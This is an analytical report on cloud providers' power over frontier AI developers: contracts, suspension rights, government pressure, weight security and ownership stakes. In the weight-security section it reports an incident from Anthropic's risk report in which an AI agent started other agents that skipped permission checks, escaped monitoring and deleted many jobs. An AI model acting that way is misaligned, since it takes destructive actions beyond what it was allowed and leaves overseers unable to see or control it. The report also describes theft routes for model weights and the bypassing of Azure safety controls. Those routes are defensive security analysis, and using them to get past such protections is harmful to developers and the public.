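In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had used stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI Service, bypassed the safety controls and sold access to others. Buyers produced harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft revoked the group's access, strengthened its safeguards and obtained a court order to seize a website the group used. In February 2025 it named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

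An AUP was not much use here because the account holders were victims of the theft. Under CoreWeave's AUP, a customer is responsible for violations by anyone using its account, even without permission. Enforcing such a rule strictly in a case like this would punish the company whose credentials were stolen and leave the thieves free to use another account. Microsoft could pursue the thieves because they had allegedly broken computer-crime laws.

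Microsoft controlled the hosted models and their filters, so it could change the filters and block misuse without taking over anyone's private software. It would not have that control over a customer training its own model. None of the customers in these three cases was training a frontier model. The cases show that providers will act against some customers, particularly when the providers face bad publicity or direct abuse of their own systems, but they are weak evidence of what a provider would do about a dangerous training run.

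### Private rules and the freedom to choose customers

A cloud provider writes the rules, decides whether a customer has broken them and carries out the penalty. AWS and CoreWeave can change the rules by posting a new version online, whereas legislatures and regulators usually have to give notice of proposed rules and let courts review their decisions. None of the four AUPs commits the provider to publishing how often it suspends customers, so outsiders cannot tell whether a provider treats small and large companies alike.

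The providers can reply that they are private businesses and may choose whom they serve, just as a landlord can refuse to renew a lease without waiting for a court to convict the tenant. On this view, Amazon should not have to host posts that encourage violence. Customers accept the terms when they sign up and can go elsewhere if they dislike them. Parler eventually found another host. A provider forced to keep serving a dangerous customer might also share the blame for any harm that followed.

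This reply is convincing for an ordinary website, which can choose among many hosts, but weaker for a frontier developer, which has few other suppliers. Lawmakers have long required some businesses that people cannot easily replace, such as telephone companies, to serve customers on equal terms. But a duty to serve every AI developer would remove one of the few ways to stop a reckless one quickly.

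Governments can also make use of a provider's discretion. AWS promises to disclose customer content to a government only when necessary to comply with the law or a binding order, but it can terminate an agreement to comply with mere "requests of governmental entities". Officials might therefore get AWS to stop a developer that they had no legal power to stop themselves. The US Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. A request without a threat may still be lawful, and it is unclear how far the protection of speech extends to training a model.

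The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal content or content that breaks their terms. All but small companies must also publish annual reports on their content moderation. However, only online platforms must provide an internal appeal, and it is uncertain whether stopping a training run would count as a decision about content.

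The public can also complain that nothing in these contracts obliges a provider to stop a dangerous customer. CoreWeave states that its AUP does not oblige it to act in any particular case. A provider could answer much of the criticism from both sides by publishing a specific rule for large training runs. The rule could specify which safety tests the developer must show it has completed, how long the developer has to reply to a concern, and which outside expert will review a suspension. The provider could still act immediately in an emergency and give its reasons afterwards. But it would remain free to waive the rule for a customer it did not want to lose.

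## Whether a provider can cut off a frontier developer

Any cloud provider can switch off a frontier developer's machines, but the contract affects how much doing so costs and who pays. Small customers accept the provider's standard terms, while frontier developers negotiate their own. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 and amended in November, shows that the company must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft very large minimum sums and has few ways to avoid paying them. It discloses much less about when those providers may cut Anthropic off.

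### Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers

A customer on AWS's standard terms can close its account at any time, and AWS can end the agreement on 30 days' notice without a reason. Anthropic has given up the customer's freedom to leave at will with its three hyperscalers in return for capacity. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," it wrote in a September draft of its prospectus, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Similar terms apply to Amazon.

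| Supplier | Amount | Period | Reported ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious, uncorrected breach |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Material breach that Microsoft fails to correct |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Default |
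| SpaceX | At most $120.5 billion | To 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, after lock-ins that end in January and March 2027 |

The dates for the three clouds come from the September draft, when the minimums for Google and Microsoft were only $111.1 billion and $31.4 billion. The later amendments seem to have left the basic terms unchanged. Infobae, citing a Data Center Dynamics report on the updated prospectus, describes all three contracts as mostly non-cancellable except for serious, uncorrected breaches. Sean adds that Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver the capacity, so it presumably owes nothing for a data centre that Amazon has not finished.

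The contracts remain largely secret. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed in October. They include a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but the list includes no cloud services contract. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements under a securities rule that lets companies withhold confidential information if it is not material. Outsiders can therefore read Anthropic's summary of what it owes, but not the clauses on suspension.

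It is also unclear whether the cloud contracts bind the provider as tightly as the customer. NDTV Profit describes Amazon's contract as non-cancellable except for a material breach by Amazon. Read literally, this means Amazon could not cancel the contract even if Anthropic seriously breached it, and Amazon is unlikely to have agreed to that. The description probably covers only Anthropic's right to cancel, since companies use a prospectus to disclose their own commitments to investors. The Broadcom leases are clearer, because neither party may cancel them unless there is a default.

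Broadcom's financing includes a penalty short of cutting Anthropic off. Broadcom accepts notes, a form of debt, in place of rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate adds $400 million a year in interest. A cloud provider could use a similar clause to penalise a developer for skipping a safety test without stopping its work.

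### Who pays when the machines stop

Suppose Anthropic decided that its next model was too dangerous to develop further and stopped using all three clouds for three months. It would have no right to cancel the contracts, and the providers would lose nothing. Spread evenly over the contract terms, the minimum payments come to about $2.9 billion a month, so three idle months would cost Anthropic $8.6 billion. That is about half of its third-quarter revenue, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports as $17.0 billion. The cost would be lower in the early years if the providers deliver the capacity gradually.

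A real pause would probably be much cheaper. Anthropic could stop training and use the same chips to serve customers, who already want more than it can supply. It might also make up later for any computing it didn't use. Mint's *Explained* describes a "true-up" clause under which Anthropic must pay Amazon any shortfall in its spending. Anthropic would pay for the idle months if the parties settle every year, but would have years to catch up if they settle only in 2036. The public terms don't establish which applies.

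Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had paused training for a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concludes from the filing that the company will not slow down for long unless the rest of the industry does too. Fixed payments also make the company reluctant to slow down, though probably less than the fear of losing to competitors does.

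However, Anthropic would probably still owe the minimum payments if Amazon suspended it for violating Amazon's acceptable-use policy, for example because a model broke into another company's computers during training. The only reported way out of those payments is a breach by Amazon, and AWS's standard terms similarly hold a suspended customer responsible for its fees. But this is an inference, since the negotiated suspension clause is not public.

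If Anthropic failed to correct the problem, Amazon could probably also terminate the contract. It would give up most of ten years of guaranteed payments and have to claim its losses in court. Courts normally reduce damages by what the provider could earn from another customer. Because compute is so scarce, Amazon would soon find new customers for ordinary GPUs. It might have more trouble finding them for Rainier, a campus it has dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models. A provider that wants to pressure a developer therefore has good reason to suspend the service rather than terminate the contract.

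Anthropic would almost certainly deny the breach, and a court might take months or years to decide who was right. A judge may leave the service off in the meantime, as happened in the Parler case.

Amazon would be in breach if it cut Anthropic off without a contractual ground, for example to help its own AI models. Anthropic could then leave and would presumably owe nothing for the capacity Amazon withheld. Microsoft seems to have more freedom to interrupt service, because Anthropic can cancel only if Microsoft's breach is "uncured". Microsoft could stop a training run, restore the service within the time allowed and keep its customer. Anthropic might still claim damages, but AWS's standard terms exclude lost profits and cap most claims at a year's fees. A similar cap in the negotiated contract would be about $11 billion at the average minimum rate, which may be less than the cost of delaying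 a frontier model.

A provider that cut off a developer over safety concerns could face the same liability. If a dangerous training run broke no written rule, the provider might have to breach its contract to stop it. AWS's standard terms let it suspend a customer whose use creates a security risk for others. A provider would be in a much better position if its negotiated terms kept that right, but whether they do is one of the most important unknowns about these contracts.

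### SpaceX's 90-day exit

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are much looser. According to the terms described in IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, the $120.5 billion is a spending ceiling, and either party can leave without giving a reason after the initial lock-ins end. If either gave notice on the day each lock-in ended, Anthropic would lose some of the capacity around the end of April 2027 and the rest around the end of June. Anthropic expects to pay $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, when SpaceX is due to have delivered all the capacity. Even at the full rate, the seven months through June would cost only $21.7 billion.

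SpaceX may be both Anthropic's largest supplier in early 2027 and the one that can leave most easily. SpaceX's monthly fee to Anthropic is higher than the average minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined, though Anthropic may well spend more than the minimum with those three.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has publicly discussed taking back the computing capacity it leases to Anthropic. SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), listed payments through May 2029. Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX had not committed to leasing its Colossus data centre for years. He called the deal a 180-day lease and said that "if compute gets super tight", SpaceX might need the capacity back, according to Barchart. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports that SpaceX later amended its prospectus to mention an initial three-month period. That period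 plus the notice period comes to roughly the 180 days Musk described.

In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts suggested that the deal would end by mid-2027. According to a second-hand account in Infobae, Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. Reportedly, neither company had given notice.

Musk says he wants flexibility because SpaceX may need the chips itself. SpaceX said in its filing that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, where Anthropic also rents capacity. But in February 2026 Musk also accused Anthropic's Claude of hating several groups of people and called this "misanthropic and evil". After the lock-ins end, SpaceX could act on such a view without proving anything about Claude's behaviour. A contractual condition on how Anthropic's AI behaves would matter mainly before then, because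 it might allow SpaceX to leave early.

SpaceX would lose a large source of revenue by cutting off Anthropic. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. The loss might be brief, however. SpaceX's finance chief told analysts in October that new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices, which suggests that other customers would want it.

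### What the developer could fall back on

A provider's threat to cut off a developer is weaker when the developer has other providers. Besides the companies in the table, Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting chips from two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Zvi quotes. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found a further commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai, which appears in Akamai's filings but not in Anthropic's prospectus. Someone relying on the prospectus could therefore underestimate how many alternatives Anthropic has.

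Extra chips are useful only if the developer's software can run on them. Anthropic's software already works with Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Anthropic can therefore move many small jobs fairly easily when a supplier withdraws. Moving a frontier training run is harder, because the developer needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips elsewhere. If those chips are of a different type, engineers may also have to adapt and retest the training software.

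Under Anthropic Direct, the programme of leased chips in dedicated sites, Anthropic makes separate commitments for the chips and the buildings, so it would not automatically lose the chips if it fell out with a site's operator. It could try to move them, but it would need another building with enough power and cooling. The operator could also cut the electricity during the dispute.

OpenAI has taken a similar route with Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme whose costs it expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. OpenAI once depended on Microsoft for its cloud computing, so Stargate reduces Microsoft's power over it. But OpenAI still depends on another cloud provider, Oracle, which supplies the computing at Stargate's Abilene site.

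For now, the shortage of compute probably matters more than these alternatives. Anthropic has had trouble getting enough capacity from AWS, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly regard it as a competitor, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). It can sometimes buy more at short notice, but this is very expensive. Rijo reports that $5 billion of short-term compute turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

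Moving in an emergency could also be expensive. Three months of SpaceX's capacity will cost $9.3 billion at the full rate. If replacing it at short notice cost 50% more, Anthropic would pay an extra $4.65 billion. It could afford that, with more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, but it would have more trouble finding several hundred thousand unused chips.

The delay would therefore be longest if SpaceX or one of the hyperscalers withdrew while every other supplier had no spare capacity. A threat to withdraw would be much weaker if demand for AI fell and data centres stood empty.

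### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

In early 2026, the US government tried to pressure Anthropic through its business partners. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage or spying. He added that no company working with the US military could do any business with Anthropic.

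Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If Hegseth had been able to enforce his announcement as worded, they would have had to choose between their military contracts and Anthropic. The formal designation in early March was narrower, and Anthropic maintained that it covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. All three cloud companies said they would keep offering Claude to their other customers, and Microsoft also supported Anthropic in court.

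The government's designation of Anthropic as a risk did not stop cloud companies from expanding their business with it. Within weeks, Anthropic had announced new compute agreements with Google and Broadcom (6 April) and with Amazon (20 April), according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. In late March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. The judge made a preliminary finding that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it. But in April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate procurement law. The status of both cases in December 2026 is unclear.

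The formal designation left the cloud companies free to keep supplying Anthropic, and they had strong commercial reasons to do so. A valid order to stop supplying computing power would have been much harder to resist, so their response does not show that they would defy a government determined to cut off a developer.

Hegseth also used the threat to make a developer remove restrictions on its model. Governments could put the same pressure on cloud providers to make AI safer or to punish a developer for being too cautious. A provider's contract may make this easier. If Anthropic's negotiated contract keeps AWS's standard right to end an agreement at a government's request, Amazon could stop serving Anthropic after a similar threat without owing it damages.

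## Protecting model weights in a provider's data centre

A developer that rents chips has to put its model weights on machines in the provider's data centre. The usual ways of preventing theft work much better against outsiders than against the provider.

### Where the weights are during a run

During training, the weights are in the chips' memory. One copy of the hypothetical trillion-weight model from the earlier example takes up 2 terabytes, which fills the memory of at least 25 Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The chips can calculate only with unencrypted numbers, so an administrator who controls the software underneath the customer's own, or a technician who can attach equipment to the machine, may be able to copy the weights.

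The training software also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model in its current state, so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. With Adam, a common training method, a checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for this model, because it includes other numbers needed to resume training. A thief could take only the weights, which are 2 terabytes. Checkpoints are usually easier to steal than the contents of chip memory, since they stay in ordinary storage for weeks or months and a stolen password may be enough to download them.

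Developers also send weights between sites to continue training or to start serving the model to users. Encryption protects the weights well in transit, even over another company's cables, so a thief would have a better chance attacking the machines at either end.

Serving a model probably exposes its weights most, because it puts copies in many places. Claude is available in many AWS and Google Cloud regions. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, inferred from this that both companies hold Claude's weights in many ordinary data centres.

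| Stage | Who at the provider might reach the weights | Usual defences | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, in chip memory | System administrators, technicians | Separation of customers, confidential computing | Provider for the machines, developer for its software |
| Checkpoints | Storage administrators | Encryption, limited access | Developer for keys and permissions, provider for the storage |
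| Transfer between sites | Network staff | Encryption | Developer |
| Serving | Administrators and technicians at every site | All of these, plus limits on outgoing data | Both |

Suppliers can also reach the weights indirectly. A company that makes servers, network equipment or the low-level software inside them could introduce a weakness before the machines arrive, and the provider and developer might not notice.

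Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers, an arrangement they call "shared responsibility". The provider secures the building, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart, while the customer looks after its passwords, permissions and programs. The developer is at fault if one of its engineers accidentally makes a checkpoint public, and the provider is at fault if a data centre technician copies one. On a dedicated cluster, the customer may run more of the software and so take on more of the security work. The contract can settle who pays for a theft, but damages capped at a year's fees, as in AWS's standard terms, would do nothing for the public if the stolen model was dangerous.

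### RAND's attack routes and security levels

Much of the discussion of these risks uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The methods fall into nine categories, including running unauthorised code and using stolen credentials, according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*. Other categories, such as physical access, compromised suppliers and recruiting insiders, often involve the provider.

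Nevo and colleagues then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which should stop a stronger attacker than the one below.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
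| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

A dishonest provider doesn't fit this scale easily. Amazon could afford an operation at any of the first four levels and perhaps the fifth, and it would already be inside the building, whereas most attackers on the scale have to break in. A data centre that met SL4 against foreign spies might therefore offer little protection against its owner.

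The report's recommendations include keeping weights on a few closely controlled systems, making them hard to send out, and using confidential computing. SecurityWeek reports the study's warning that current methods probably cannot secure future models complex enough to need an internet connection. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* lists five settings that need protection, from training to installation on a customer's premises, and strong defences in one do not make up for weak ones in another.

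A thief may not need the weights if they can steal algorithmic insights, the discoveries about how to build and train a model. A later RAND report extended the scale to these insights and found 44 ways to steal them. They are harder to protect than weights because they are spread among people, documents and code. A host that learned a developer's training methods could use them to improve its own models without copying the weights.

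### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption makes a checkpoint unreadable without a key, so a technician who removes a disk gets nothing useful. Many customers keep the key in a service run by the cloud provider, which is convenient but leaves them relying on the provider's internal controls. A customer can instead hold the key on its own equipment and release it only when needed.

But even a customer-held key does not protect the weights while the chips are using them. The machine has to decrypt them first, and the host owns the machine. Confidential computing tries to close this gap in several steps:

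1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor.
2. The processor sets aside a protected area that the host's own software cannot read.
3. It calculates a fingerprint of the program in that area and signs the fingerprint with its secret key. This is called attestation.
4. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expected.
5. If both are correct, the developer's key server releases the key to the weights.

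A host that altered the program would produce the wrong fingerprint and never receive the key. The developer still has to trust the company that made the processor, because that company could sign a false fingerprint. The developer also has to trust its own program, since attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of flaws.

Nvidia has supported confidential computing on its AI chips since the H100. According to its technical documents, the H100 works with a protected area on an Intel or AMD processor and encrypts the data passing between the two. It does not encrypt the memory attached to the chip, which Nvidia considers hard to tap because it is in the same package. Azure and Google Cloud have offered machines that protect a single H100, but the trillion-weight model needs 25 of them. For larger systems, Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts the links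 between chips, and the company presents its 2026 Vera Rubin system as the first to protect a whole rack. A frontier training run would need the protection to work across thousands of racks without slowing them much, and there seems to be no public evidence that anyone has done this.

Amazon takes a different approach with Nitro, the hardware and software underneath its cloud servers, including those with its own Trainium chips. AWS designed Nitro so that its operators cannot log in to a customer's machine or read its memory. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap that would undermine these claims. In 2024 AWS also announced plans to encrypt data all the way to Trainium2 and Blackwell chips, but the announcement doesn't establish whether customers can use this today.

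Google uses protected environments on its tensor processing units (TPUs) for Private AI Compute, a service it introduced in November 2025. The service is meant to hide users' personal data from Google while Google's models process them. This shows that a TPU system can support such protection, but it does not show that Anthropic can use it to hide Claude's weights from Google.

Trainium and TPUs also require the customer to trust the host's attestation of the hardware, because the host designed the chip. Better engineering alone cannot solve this problem. If Anthropic rented Nvidia chips from Amazon, Nvidia could vouch for the hardware, but on Trainium the attestation would come from Amazon, the company Anthropic wanted protection from. Independent reviewers could inspect the design, but Anthropic would still have to trust that Amazon had installed what they reviewed.

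Physical access weakens the protection on Nvidia's systems too. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to a server defeat the protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors using cheap equipment. The attacker could then forge the evidence that a customer uses to check an Nvidia chip. Intel and AMD don't consider their products responsible for stopping such physical attacks, which is a serious limitation when the possible thief is the data centre's owner. A host would still have to tamper with the machines without its customer or its own honest staff finding out.

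### Limits on outgoing data and two-person approval

A simpler defence is to limit how fast data can leave the data centre, since the weights are so large. The hypothetical model's 2 terabytes would take about four and a half hours to copy out at 1 gigabit a second, but over 18 days at 10 megabits a second, which would give security staff days to notice a theft. A developer could still serve many customers under the lower limit because answers to users take up far less room. At about four bytes for each token (a fragment of a word), 10 megabits a second is enough for more than 300,000 tokens a second.

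A thief could shorten the transfer to less than five days by compressing the weights from sixteen bits each to four, with some loss of quality. Weights are also harder to protect when training runs across several sites, because the sites regularly exchange data as large as the model. The developer has to allow that traffic while making sure it goes only to approved machines. Network restrictions offer little protection against the host, which controls the network equipment and whose staff could carry a disk out of the building.

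Two-person approval prevents one employee from copying the weights alone. Under plans Anthropic first published in October 2024, engineers would have no permanent access to weights (Anthropic, 2026). For temporary access, they would have to give a reason, use a physical security device and get another employee's approval. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights to catch intruders. The AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 included two-person approval and limits on outgoing data (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

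Such approval protects only against the actions it covers. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post, recounts an incident from Anthropic's own report in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletion, since its automated monitoring did not cover them. They are not known to have accessed any weights, but the incident shows that an AI agent can get around controls designed for people.

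The developer's approval system also does not bind the provider's staff, who may be able to access the machine through the underlying hardware or software. Nitro's ban on operator access addresses this risk for individual AWS employees. It offers less protection if Amazon's leadership orders the access, because Amazon writes the Nitro software and could change it.

### Where developers stood in 2026

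Anthropic's August 2026 report lists ten controls on its weights, including hardware keys, hourly login renewal for privileged cloud accounts and a ban on unapproved programs. Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten from the public version without saying which six. As rud.is explains, the protections are meant to stop criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. Anthropic believes no other frontier developer can stop such states either.

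ASL-3 is therefore not the same as SL3, despite the similar name. One of RAND's main aims at SL3 was to reduce the risk from insiders, while Anthropic excludes the insiders with the most access from ASL-3's scope. Google DeepMind's safety framework also uses RAND's scale. In 2025 it recommended SL2 for several dangerous capabilities and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations do not show what level Google has reached.

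The main cloud providers usually publish audits against general standards such as ISO 27001 rather than a RAND security level. Such an audit can confirm that a provider controls who enters its buildings and reviews its administrators' access, but it does not test whether a foreign intelligence service, or the provider's own management, could copy a customer's model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends security of roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic does not promise to meet this recommendation unilaterally, but it does promise to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* noted the same commitment in the version published in February. In 2024, Nevo and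 colleagues judged SL5 out of reach and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security is unevenly developed, which gives attackers more places to try. Its efforts to stop rivals from training on Claude's answers may also make stealing the weights more attractive. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody took any weights. Sending questions to a model is much more limited access than having its weights, but the case shows how an outside company can become the weak point.

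### The dispute over ASL-3 and cloud hosts

In November 2025, Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. Version 2.2 of the policy, adopted that May, promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams". Habryka reasoned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might have such teams, and that a team with a senior executive's support could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines running Claude, alter the access records and extract the weights.

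Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, answered that an attack by a host was outside its scope because the policy excluded "sophisticated insiders". These included any insider who had lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or was allowed to request temporary access.

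The argument then centred on whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders. Karnofsky pointed to a definition from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, that seemed to support his broader reading. Habryka thought "insiders" meant people who worked at Anthropic. He estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, compared with the 50 to 100 that he and others had assumed.

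The text supports Habryka on this point, though not conclusively. The definition is in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the exclusion by referring to the small number of "employees" who might be able to steal a model. The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. But the definition itself depends on access and does not mention who employs the insider.

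Karnofsky later explained that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at the cloud companies had it. This made his position harder to defend, because a data-centre manager who can reach the machines but has no permission to see the weights would then not count as a sophisticated insider, and the promise would still apply. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it difficult to extract the weights, but said he was not personally confident of that.

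Anthropic had another possible defence, because the policy also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could develop new attacks using unknown software flaws. Habryka objected that stealing from one's own data centre would not require such an attack, and that any list including Amazon and Google would have far more than ten members. His first objection is weak because the exclusion depends on what a group is capable of, whatever method it uses. Google's security researchers regularly find unknown flaws, so Google could well be on the list. The second objection is stronger, but nobody outside Anthropic knows which groups the company had in mind.

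The participants also disagreed about whether a host would ever try to steal model weights. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, considered it practically impossible because executives would risk prison and Microsoft would suffer permanent damage. Habryka guessed that there was about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. He imagined that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and that theft raised its chance of having that model by 10 percentage points. The theft would then be worth 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, it would pay financially unless exposure cost Microsoft more than 30% of its value. This calculation leaves out the threat of prison, which probably matters more to the executives who would have to order the theft.

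Karnofsky's more general defence was that ASL-3 mainly addressed the danger from terrorists and other small groups, and that theft by a cloud company would add little to it. This is a good reason to give hosts a lower priority, but it doesn't make the original promise clearer. It also becomes less persuasive as models grow more valuable and more hosts develop their own models, as SpaceX does.

Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer policy. The July 2026 version no longer lists attackers for ASL-3 and does not define "insider", so the disputed wording is gone, but whether a host's staff count as insiders is still unsettled. The August report still includes corporate spies among the attackers Anthropic aims to stop and excludes sophisticated insiders. For automated AI research, the July policy adds that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as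 threats to their weights. No such regime exists yet, but under this recommendation a company could eventually trust its host because the host had accepted outside oversight.

### Secrecy and inspection

Encryption that prevents a cloud provider from stealing weights also prevents it from examining them. If Amazon holds the keys to a developer's model, it can search the developer's files for evidence of a dangerous project, but it can also copy the model. If only the developer holds the keys, Amazon can do neither, and a government that ordered Amazon to hand over the weights would receive unreadable data and have to approach the developer instead.

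Providers could still often recognise a large training run from its chip count and power use, so they would lose less than this suggests. But they could no longer look more closely at a run when those signals gave them a reason to.

Heim and colleagues suggest that further research could make confidential computing usable for inspection. An auditor would read the developer's training program in private and record its fingerprint. The hardware would later attest that only this program had run on the rented machines. The provider could check the attestation without seeing the program, the data or the weights.

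Verifying a real training run by its software fingerprint would be difficult because engineers often change the software while training is under way, and the auditor would have to approve a new fingerprint after every change. The auditor also could not learn anything about the training data from the fingerprint unless the program recorded the data in a form that the auditor could check. The evidence is only as reliable as the hardware. The developer might welcome a chip whose secrets nobody can extract, but a government would also want to be sure that the developer had not tampered with it.

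Hosted models raise a similar problem. Amazon stores some customers' conversations with models on Bedrock to look for abuse. It could not do this if only the model's protected environment could read them. The developer could put an automatic filter inside that environment and have it report only suspicious conversations, but some abuse becomes visible only across many requests. According to rud.is, this is why Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Someone has to be able to read those records, and under such an arrangement it would be the developer, even though the host was supposed to be checking the developer's model.

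## What the providers own and earn in OpenAI and Anthropic

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own stakes in the developers whose models they host. They also earn money by renting computers to these developers and reselling the models to cloud customers. Amazon and Microsoft have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google has invested only in Anthropic. None of the three controls either developer's board.

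The Anthropic figures in the table are from its Nasdaq listing on 19 November 2026 unless they carry an earlier date. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so its figures are older and less complete.

| | Microsoft in OpenAI | Amazon in OpenAI | Amazon in Anthropic | Google in Anthropic | Microsoft in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invested | $11.6 billion (September 2025) | $15 billion (February 2026) | $18 billion (July 2026) | About $33 billion | Up to $5 billion (agreed November 2025), plus shares bought at the listing |
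| Promised | $13 billion in total, including the above | $35 billion more, with conditions | Up to $15 billion more, with conditions | Up to $10 billion more, with conditions | Nothing further announced |
| Economic stake | 27% (October 2025); about 23% (estimate, March 2026) | About 2%, or 6% with the further $35 billion (estimate, March 2026) | About 14.6% of issued shares; close to 11% fully diluted | About 13.6% of issued shares; nearly 10% fully diluted | Below 5% |
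| Votes and board | No board seat; gave up its observer in July 2024 | No board rights announced | No votes, board seat or observer | No votes; no board seat or observer (March 2025) | No board rights announced |
| Developer's compute commitment | $250 billion of additional Azure services (October 2025) | $138 billion (February 2026) | At least $110.0 billion to 2036 | At least $121.3 billion to 2033 | At least $44.9 billion to 2033 |
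| Resale and revenue | Azure sales, and a capped share of OpenAI's revenue to 2030 | Sales on AWS | Fee on Claude sales | Fee on Claude sales | Fee on Claude sales |
| Exclusivity | Mostly ended in April 2026 | Only outside cloud to distribute OpenAI's Frontier platform (February 2026) | None | None | None |

### OpenAI since the 2025 recapitalisation

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Microsoft received about 27% of it, a stake the companies valued at roughly $135 billion. The non-profit that had controlled OpenAI, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% and the right to appoint the board, which gave it much more say than Microsoft over who runs the business.

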